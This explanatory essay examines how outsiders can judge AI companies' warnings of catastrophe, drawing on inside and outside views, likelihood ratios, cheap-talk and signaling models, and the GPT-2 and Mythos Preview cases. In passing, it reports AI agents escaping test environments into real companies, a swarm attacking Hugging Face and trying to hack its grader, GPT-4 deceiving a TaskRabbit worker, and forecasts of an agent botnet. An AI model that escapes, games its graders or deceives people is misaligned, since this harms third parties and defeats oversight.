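# How an outside observer should weigh AI companies' warnings of catastrophe

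## What AI companies have warned of, and what inside and outside views are

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have warned that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. The term "AI catastrophe" covers both outcomes. Few people who hear these warnings can check the technical arguments behind them, and the companies sell the technology they are warning about. Outsiders therefore have to judge the warnings by other means, such as what the companies stand to gain and how similar warnings have turned out. Psychologists call an estimate made this way an outside view, and one based on the details of the case itself an inside view.

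On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, and self-improving AI does the research that produces its own successors. Coxon added that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

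The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* shows that Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines. He argued that the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure around it, without calling it fake, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He also distinguished between his two employers in a passage quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understand the stakes but race anyway because they believe no rival would act as responsibly.

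Two of his former colleagues soon backed him in public, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* printed both replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at the company and was speaking only for himself, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. As reasons for concern, he wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and that models from more than one developer had recently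 hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without being asked to.

The timing invited suspicion because Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June and, Nolan reported, aimed to list as early as mid-October at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a public-relations blunder or calculated "fear marketing". One blogger, Trent (2026), wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic did not need a new marketing department because it already had one, "existential risk". Coxon had anticipated the charge. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, and he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested.

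### The warnings since 2015

Coxon's post followed a long series of warnings. In February 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading developers signed it: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, and hundreds of other academics and executives. Hinton had left Google that month to speak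 freely about the risk (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

In a podcast interview in October 2023, Amodei put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%. In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In January 2026 he followed with a 38-page essay on the "real danger" of civilisation-level damage, which he shared with Axios before publication (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). That July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

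The fullest of these warnings came on 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon's resignation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei feared that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

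His other reason was an incident at OpenAI. During a test, a swarm of the company's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. No one was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei worried that more capable agents might misbehave in similar ways. He wrote that within six to twelve months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The scale would grow if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

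Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, some of which would be legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. None of these steps would halt training. In 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, Amodei had seen little sense in a slowdown. By 2026 he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposal.

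On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where the first limit should lie or who would check compliance. Hubinger worries that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, whereas Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, in a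 passage quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

News coverage tends to run these statements together, although the speakers made different claims.

| Speaker and date | What could happen | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2015 | The end of humanity | No date | No figure; "probably" the greatest threat |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | No date | No figure |
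| Amodei, 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | No date | 10–25% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Everyone dies | End of the decade | No figure; "could" |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Everyone dies | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Marks, September 2026 | Extinction or similarly bad outcomes | The next few years | No figure; "could" |
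| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of agents takes over the internet | 6–12 months | No figure; a "worry" |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | People lose control of their future | No date | No figure |

Only Hubinger gave an outcome, a period and a probability together. His 10% is compatible with Amodei's 25%, because things could go very badly without everyone dying. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, so it doesn't mean a 10% chance of extinction by 2030. If the risk were spread evenly, it would be about 1% a year and a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may well think the risk is uneven, but his post leaves this unclear. Amodei's period of six to twelve months, the shortest in the table, is for a botnet rather than extinction. It also concerns what a swarm could be capable of, which is a weaker claim than predicting an attack.

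People in the field call such a number a p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Hinton has put his at 10 to 20%, and Musk has gone as high as 20%. A p(doom) is a statement of personal belief, since there are no past superintelligences to count the way an insurer counts past house fires to estimate the chance of another. The Next Web pointed out that Hubinger was giving his own estimate, not a company forecast. Many serious researchers put the figure far lower, some at effectively zero.

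The number also depends on what people do. In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the right choices could make the risks very small. On that account, a p(doom) combines a guess about how dangerous the technology is with a guess about how carefully people will handle it. Two researchers who agree about the technology could still give different figures because one has more faith in governments.

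### Inside view and outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the distinction with Amos Tversky, liked to explain it with a mistake of his own, which he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. The team included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert and dean of the Hebrew University's school of education. After about a year of weekly meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons.

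Kahneman then asked everyone to write down how long the team would need to deliver a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers centred on two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half. He next asked Fox how other teams had fared when they built a curriculum from nothing. Fox, visibly embarrassed, replied that about 40% of them had never finished. Of those that did, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman asked how their own team compared in skill and resources, and Fox said it was below average, but not by much. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but the ministry never used it.

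The two-year answers came from the inside view. Each member looked at the plan and the chapters already written and projected the work forward, without allowing for delays that nobody could foresee. Fox's answer about other teams came from the outside view, which compares a new case with a set of past cases called the reference class. His reference class was teams that had tried to write a new curriculum, and its base rate of failure was about 40%. He didn't need a theory of why curriculum projects run late. A forecaster using the outside view starts from the distribution of outcomes in the reference class and moves away from it only for a definite reason. Fox's rating of the team gave no reason to expect better than the usual result. He had known the other teams' record all along, but his own written estimate had also fallen in the two-year range.

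Marks takes the inside view of AI, arguing that because there is no reliable alignment method and models have already broken out of tests, more capable models could do far worse. Someone taking the outside view would set that mechanism aside and might ask how often predictions of technological doom have come true, or how often an industry that admitted a danger in its own product turned out to be right. These reference classes give very different base rates, and critics of outside-view reasoning object that nothing in the past is similar enough to superintelligence to be a fair comparison.

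Kahneman's colleagues in the curriculum story overrated their own abilities. The same fault could make AI researchers' warnings err in either direction. The warnings would be too strong if researchers overrated their chance of building superintelligence soon, and too weak if they overrated their chance of controlling it.

An outside view can also rest on deference to informed people. To defer is to adopt someone's estimate because of who they are or what they know, without checking their reasons, as most patients do with a surgeon. A reader who sees Hubinger's figure and then believes the risk is about 10% has deferred to Hubinger. A reader who averages that figure with those of researchers who expect no catastrophe has also deferred, but to a wider group.

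An observer can treat a warning as evidence and ask how strong it is, rather than adopting the speaker's figure or ignoring it. The likelihood ratio measures that strength. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds in 95% of fires and on 5% of evenings without one. The ratio is 19, and the household should check for a fire. If burnt toast sets the alarm off so often that it also sounds on 95% of evenings without a fire, the ratio falls to 1. The alarm is then no evidence either way, and the house may still be on fire.

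To update on the evidence, a person multiplies their prior odds for the claim by this ratio. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 99 (a probability of 1%) and sees evidence with a ratio of 3 should move to odds of 3 to 99, or about 3%. With company warnings, the hard part to estimate is the denominator, which is the probability that Anthropic's staff would talk this way if no catastrophe were coming.

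### Three readings of a warning

Someone who cannot assess alignment research will find the warnings hard to check and hard to dismiss. Axios called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but said it seemed "reckless not to take them seriously" because the people who issued them have seen models that the public has not. The size of a warning's audience does not help in judging it. Lichtenberg compared Coxon's 100 million views with the roughly 6 million for a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He attributed the difference partly to the public's growing anger over data centres and partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein named an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades spread true claims as readily as false ones, so Coxon's reach makes neither him nor Leike more credible.

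An observer can read the warnings in three ways. They may be promotion, since saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful, and rules written in alarm may favor the firms already in the lead. They may be sincere and well founded, coming from people who work with the systems every day and know how little of the safety problem they have solved. Or they may be sincere and mistaken, because people can sincerely share a belief that rests on a bad argument.

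If the companies would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer should not change their estimate of the risk. That is no reason to think AI is safe. Proof that the speakers believe their warnings would rule out pure promotion, but it would not show that the warnings are correct.

More than one reading can fit the same warning. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) took Coxon's fear to be heartfelt but still saw his resignation as part of an organised media strategy. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. An employee may post out of real fear, and the employer may still profit from the post. Different parts of a single essay can also call for different readings. *We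 Must Pace the Frontier* describes the Hugging Face attack, which the independent evaluator METR had investigated, and makes a forecast about botnets, which nobody could yet check. A reader can accept the account, doubt the forecast, and think that Anthropic gains from both.

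## The view that the warnings are promotion

Critics who regard the warnings as a sales technique often call them "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour quotes this definition in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel's essay on the subject, *You're Doing It Wrong*, drew the attention of the people who made Vice's technology podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

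Vinsel's definition is about critics. Someone who warns that an app can control its users' minds has accepted and repeated the maker's boast about how well the app works. With AI, the makers issue the warning themselves, and the word's meaning has shifted to cover this. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, uses it for "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech".

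A warning is hype only if it exaggerates, so the critics also need a reason to think this one does. Seymour's reason concerns the word "goal". Researchers say that a language model has a goal when that description predicts its output well, just as someone might say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. Seymour thinks the argument for extinction relies on mistaking this description for a real cause that can produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown and gathering resources. His objection bears more on the long-range forecasts than on the events of 2026, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did break into a real company, however their goals are best described.

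The promotional reading contains at least four separate claims about how a company gains, and each needs a different audience to believe the warning.

| How the warning is meant to work | Who must believe it | What the company gains | What an observer should see if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising capability | Customers and investors | Sales and a higher valuation | Claims of danger that outrun what the models can do |
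| Shutting out rivals | Legislators and officials | Rules that hurt competitors more, or that let leading firms stop competing | Support for such rules, and opposition to rules that fall mainly on the company itself |
| Distraction | Journalists, voters and legislators | Less pressure over harms that AI already causes | People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms |
| Status | Researchers and the company's own staff | Easier hiring and more committed employees | Warnings that come with a claim to be the responsible developer |

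In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) called the first three "clearly false". He argued that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, that researchers with no company ties share the concern, and that such plots, if they existed, "would be incredibly dumb". The last argument is a claim about business strategy, and it holds up better against some of the four than others.

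### Advertising to customers and investors

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the fullest case that the warnings are promotion. He argues that because AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative, the companies have to persuade people that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. If AI can end civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He notes that investors have put in hundreds of billions of dollars since March 2023, when Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock-market listings when he wrote.

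The Canadian technology critic Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise holds that stories about rogue agents generate press coverage and impress potential investors. Jones points out that other companies would pay a high price for a tenth of that coverage, and complains of being unable to tell whether a new "catastrophe" is real or a sign that a share sale is coming.

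A smaller example shows how a company can make its product sound more alarming than the facts warrant. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it published a system card, a document describing the model's training, tests and failures. The card described how GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that the card left out the testers' prompts and interventions. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, and Quanta suggests that OpenAI told the scarier version because it may be "the best advertising money can't buy".

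The case that the warnings are promotion is weaker for customers than for investors, because a business choosing software has good reason to avoid a supplier who admits to having no reliable way of controlling its product. Serazio's own research supports this, since it suggests that the companies' paid advertising mostly sells convenience. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes offer help with book clubs, a child's fan letter and a eulogy.

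As a pitch to investors, the strategy is less foolish than Alexander allows. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% gains little by selling their shares, because extinction would wipe out every other investment too. In the other 90% of cases, the company might become the most valuable in history. Seymour's editors wrote in a caption that the warnings haven't "hurt business". But business might have grown faster without them, and investors also have to price in lawsuits, strict regulation and delay. Amodei called for slower progress weeks before Anthropic hoped to list, which is an odd way to attract investors who would be paying for growth.

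The timing of the September warnings is weak evidence for or against the view that they are promotion, because a company that warns every year will also warn in the year it goes public.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Critics often cite two occasions when a company announced a model and then held it back as too risky. These cases are useful because outsiders later learned what each model could do.

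On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but published only a version less than a tenth of that size. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam, and it called its decision an experiment in how to release such systems. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release. Some academics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity with claims that nobody outside the company could check.

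OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already trained and published a model of the same size. GPT-2 could write a few convincing paragraphs before it repeated itself or became incoherent. Its best-known use was a text adventure game, AI Dungeon. Machine-written spam and fake news became common some years later, but people made them with far stronger models. OpenAI had foreseen the problem but greatly overestimated how much GPT-2 would contribute to it.

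Events that year also fit the investor theory. OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But Alexander reports that Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time, constantly insisted to colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release, and warnings made to colleagues are unlikely to be promotion.

The second case began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave about fifty organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. On a podcast, Altman dismissed this as "fear-based marketing" and likened it to announcing a bomb and then selling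 people the shelter. Anthropic is a direct competitor of OpenAI, which limited a cybersecurity version of its own model to vetted users that same month.

Mythos Preview was about as capable as Anthropic had said. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that it was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, with no defenders fighting back. In a single release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. The best evidence for the sceptics came from AISLE, a security company, which showed that small, cheap models could spot several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised when given the right piece of code. Anthropic's lead was therefore narrower than its announcement implied, though much of the difficulty lies in finding that code among millions of lines.

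If the warnings are advertising, they should overstate what the models can do, which fits GPT-2 much better than Mythos Preview. An observer who concluded from GPT-2 that such warnings are always hype would have been wrong about Mythos Preview seven years later. But both warnings were about people misusing the models, and outsiders could check them within months, so neither case can show whether the same companies exaggerate when they warn of extinction.

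### Rules that shut out rivals

Alexander calls regulatory capture the most popular of the stories that explain the warnings as promotion. If AI is dangerous enough, a government might allow only a few large, well-connected companies to build it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

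Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but it doesn't address the suspicion that such a law might burden large rivals more than it burdens Anthropic, which already did much of what SB 53 requires.

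Another version of the charge leaves start-ups out. *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026) argues that the American giants fear competition. They would like to stop competing with each other and to be protected from China, and warnings of extinction may get them both. Amodei's September plan fits this argument in one respect, because it includes agreed limits on the rate of progress, which competition law might otherwise forbid. Amodei has also long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Yet the plan also invites in outside inspectors, which firms that wanted a comfortable cartel would have little reason to do.

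Other critics care more about who writes the rules than about which firms the rules favour. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, sees the immediate danger in letting AI's builders decide how society governs it. Stoller first published the essay on 11 September, the day before Amodei offered such a set of rules. Matthew Petti, in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), argues that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Both dangers would exist even if every warning were sincere. Frightened legislators may well turn to the experts they know, many of whom work for the companies.

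Alexander's argument about strategy is strongest here. A company that tells legislators its product could kill everyone cannot control what they do next, and a ban or a long moratorium would hurt the market leader most. Much of the industry also seems to see the warnings as a threat. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups, wanting AI left unregulated, are spreading the claim that safety warnings are a "psyop", a psychological operation run for big technology companies. Johnston says this claim has gained ground with several politicians and in the White House. If frightening officials were a dependable way to get favourable rules, the industry would have less reason to fight the warnings.

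Johnston's evidence doesn't clear Anthropic, since one company can seek rules that its competitors hate. But it does mean that some of the scepticism is commercially motivated too. An observer who discounts Anthropic's warnings because the company might profit should similarly discount reassurance from investors who would profit from having no rules. Lobbying records test the capture theory better than either side's posts, because they show which rules a company supported once specific wording had been proposed.

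### Drawing attention from present harms

The charge that these warnings distract from AI's present harms dates back at least to the 2023 extinction statement. On the day the statement appeared, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, a group that studies the harms of AI, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Baker argued that talk of hypothetical dangers drew the attention of the public and regulators away from algorithmic bias, exploited labour, stolen data and AI's energy use. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them.

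Critics in 2026 made the same argument with newer examples. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, listed pollution, disinformation and AI tools that undress people in photographs. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) called the apocalypse a way to misdirect opposition and regulation. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, blamed an obsessed press for overlooking the collapse of America's public-interest regulators. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that constant talk of the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse. His claim could be true even if nobody intended to distract anyone.

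Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Each participant read one of three kinds of news headlines. Some presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and some stressed its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various dangers.

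Reading the catastrophic headlines raised people's concern about catastrophe but did not lower their concern about bias and other immediate harms. If the distraction theory were right, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. Participants in general worried much more about the immediate harms than about extinction.

The experiments measured what people felt shortly after reading a few headlines, not how newspapers allocate space or legislatures allocate time. Newspaper space and legislative time are more limited than a reader's capacity to worry. A parliament that devotes its one AI bill to catastrophic risk may not return to copyright for some time. The study therefore weakens Baker's worry about regulators less than it weakens the worry about the public.

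Distraction seems unlikely to work as a deliberate plan. A company that wanted people to stop asking about its water use could keep quiet, whereas a warning of extinction brings scrutiny from reporters and legislators. Tenbarge, Marx and Marcus all responded to Coxon's resignation by writing about AI's other harms, and the attention he had attracted gave them a larger audience.

### Status and recruitment

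When companies talk of extinction, they also tell people who work on AI that nothing else matters as much. According to the summary of Seymour's article, the insiders mean that their own work is "maximally important". The companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom could be rich wherever they went, so a sense of historic purpose is valuable to offer them. For the offer to work, the danger must be real and this company must be the one that will handle it properly. Seymour says the insiders justify carrying on by reasoning that if conscientious people don't build the technology, worse people will. He notes that fear of AI was part of the original case for founding OpenAI in 2015, as a competitor to the Google-owned DeepMind.

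The column *The Psychology of AI Doom*, written during the debate over an earlier Californian safety bill, SB 1047, describes how this can affect individuals. It says that warnings make the speaker more visible and let them play saviour: "Unlike the dangerous AI products of my competitors, mine will be safe!" It also describes people who began with mild statements, received attention and praise, and became more alarmist over time. They need not be lying, since they may believe each statement when they make it, even if praise for earlier statements influenced what they say.

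Coxon reports that Anthropic's staff trust no rival to act as responsibly as Anthropic. This supports part of the theory, because a recruiter would want them to believe it. But they would also say this if they had thought the matter through and were right, so their conviction is poor evidence of how they came to hold it.

The critics rarely consider that recruiting by fear can backfire. People who join a company because they think AI could be catastrophic may leave if they decide the company is making matters worse. Besides Coxon, Alexander names Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in 2024 and also set up a nonprofit. OpenAI's most damaging loss of this kind was Amodei, who left with several colleagues and started its strongest competitor.

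Sceptics also benefit from attention, so if wanting it discredits a warning, it should discredit a popular debunking too. Bode and Tenbarge both stressed how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Bode said four months, and Tenbarge said as little as six weeks. Marcus thinks extinction by 2030 is not worth worrying about, but he objected to the attacks on Coxon's record and pointed out that Coxon had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

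### Benefit and motive

Many of the writers who call the warnings advertising do not call them dishonest. Serazio considers them part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the 2023 statement "just a form of bluffing" and then told Popular Science of its signatories, "They mean well. Most of them." Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, thinks the September warnings were more than marketing, though he sees no reason to believe them. Doctorow and Baker go further and claim to know why the companies issue the warnings.

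Evidence that a company gains from a warning supports the claim that the warning works as promotion, but mostly leaves open whether the company issued it for that reason. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated a similar problem with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they closed the bootleggers' legal competitors for a day. Nobody could tell from the bootleggers' profits whether the Baptists were sincere or whether drinking was harmful. An AI company can employ some people who believe its warnings and others who support them for gain, and some employees may have both motives.

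To show that promotion is the motive, a critic would need evidence that companies issue warnings when doing so benefits them. For instance, a company might make stronger warnings when it needs money, or stop when the warnings begin to drive customers away. If a company kept warning even though it lost business by doing so, it would be hard to explain the warnings as promotion.

Profit can also shape what the public hears without anyone planning it. Suppose ten founders each hold a different, honest opinion about AI, and investors prefer the one who thinks it could end the world. That founder's company grows and its warnings reach millions of people, while the other nine companies run out of money. The surviving founder is sincere, but the public hears far more alarm than the average of the ten opinions would justify.

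## The view that a warning against one's own product is credible

Critics who call the warnings promotion assume that the companies gain from them. Many other people find the warnings believable because they assume that the companies lose by them. Buyers learn little when a car maker says its cars are safe, because it would say so whether or not it was true, but they stop driving when it says the brakes may fail. The warning about the brakes is an admission against interest, meaning a statement that damages whoever makes it.

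Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

1. Companies normally play down the dangers of what they sell, because admitting a danger costs them money.
2. A company that admits one anyway therefore probably believes that it is real.
3. OpenAI and Anthropic say their own technology could kill everyone, so they probably believe it.
4. They know the technology better than outsiders do.
5. Outsiders should therefore worry more than they did before the warning.

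The argument depends on an unstated assumption that this admission hurts the companies. Tobacco firms had an obvious reason to hide the link with cancer, since nobody smokes more because cigarettes are deadly. But a warning that AI software could end civilisation also implies that the software is powerful, which might well attract investors.

The behavior of other technology executives is some evidence that the warnings harm the companies that issue them. In 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Wired that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told The New Yorker that he had never worried about the technology. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg tried in 2014 to persuade Elon Musk to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook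 would do harm. If talk of extinction were plainly good for business, these men would have had a reason to join in. Still, a warning that would only embarrass Microsoft might help a young company attract investors and recruits.

The harm a warning does to the company that issues it can also change over time. The trade site State of AI, in *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), argued that the warnings had long done Anthropic little harm and had even helped it, because they set it apart as the careful company. But by September 2026, banks were preparing to sell its shares, and no bank wants investors to read that its client's head of alignment has no plan for superintelligence.

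### What a listener can learn from cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not in itself leave the speaker worse off, whether it is true or false. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from such a statement. In their model, a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. The sender is free to lie, and the receiver knows what the sender wants.

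If the sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender can tell the truth. If their interests are directly opposed, the receiver ignores the message, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* calls "babbling". If their interests partly align, the sender can credibly report only a rough range.

Suppose the danger of a new AI model is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and only the company knows the value. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The company wants them 10 points stricter, because strict rules also keep out rivals. The regulator can't trust an exact figure, since the company has a reason to inflate it. The most the company can credibly convey is whether the danger is above or below 30.

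Suppose the regulator responds to "low" with rules of strictness 15, the midpoint between 0 and 30, and to "high" with 65, the midpoint between 30 and 100. If the danger is exactly 30, the company wants rules of strictness 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the messages. It does better by saying "low" if the danger is below 30 and "high" if it is above 30, so the regulator can believe either message.

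If the company wants rules 10 points looser than the danger warrants, the same reasoning moves the dividing line to 70, so "high" now means somewhere between 70 and 100. A warning raises the regulator's guess from 50 to 85 if the company wants looser rules, but only to 65 if it wants stricter ones. If the company wanted rules 25 points stricter than the danger warranted, it would say "high" every time and the regulator would learn nothing.

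A statement can therefore be informative even if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under certain assumptions, such statements are more informative when the speaker's and listener's preferences are closer. An AI company's staff share one large interest with everyone else, because they would die in an extinction too. That gives those who believe in the danger a reason to speak honestly about it, but it doesn't restrain someone who thinks the danger is imaginary and the publicity useful.

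### When an act proves more than a statement

People often trust acts more than words because acts take money or effort. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that this alone is not enough to justify the trust. He imagined an employer who cannot tell productive workers, each worth 2 to the firm, from less productive ones, each worth 1. Education in this example doesn't raise anyone's productivity, but each unit costs the productive workers half as much as it costs the others, counting effort as well as money.

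Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would end up with 2 minus 1.5, or 0.5, so he does better by taking the lower wage. A productive worker who studies ends up with 2 minus 0.75, or 1.25, which is more than the lower wage. The employer can therefore tell them apart, and could do so with any requirement between 1 and 2 units. Below 1 unit everyone studies, and above 2 nobody does, so in both cases the employer learns nothing from education.

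An act distinguishes believers from pretenders only if pretenders would be unwilling to do it. Resigning and giving up valuable shares is costly for a researcher, but one who did not believe in the danger might still do it for fame or a better job.

Spence also noted that people who expect to return to a market have a reason to report accurately, since they will want to be believed next time. This should restrain AI companies, which make public statements constantly. It restrains them least when they warn of extinction, because a warning with no date can never be proved false. Amodei puts more of his reputation at stake when he worries about a botnet within six to twelve months.

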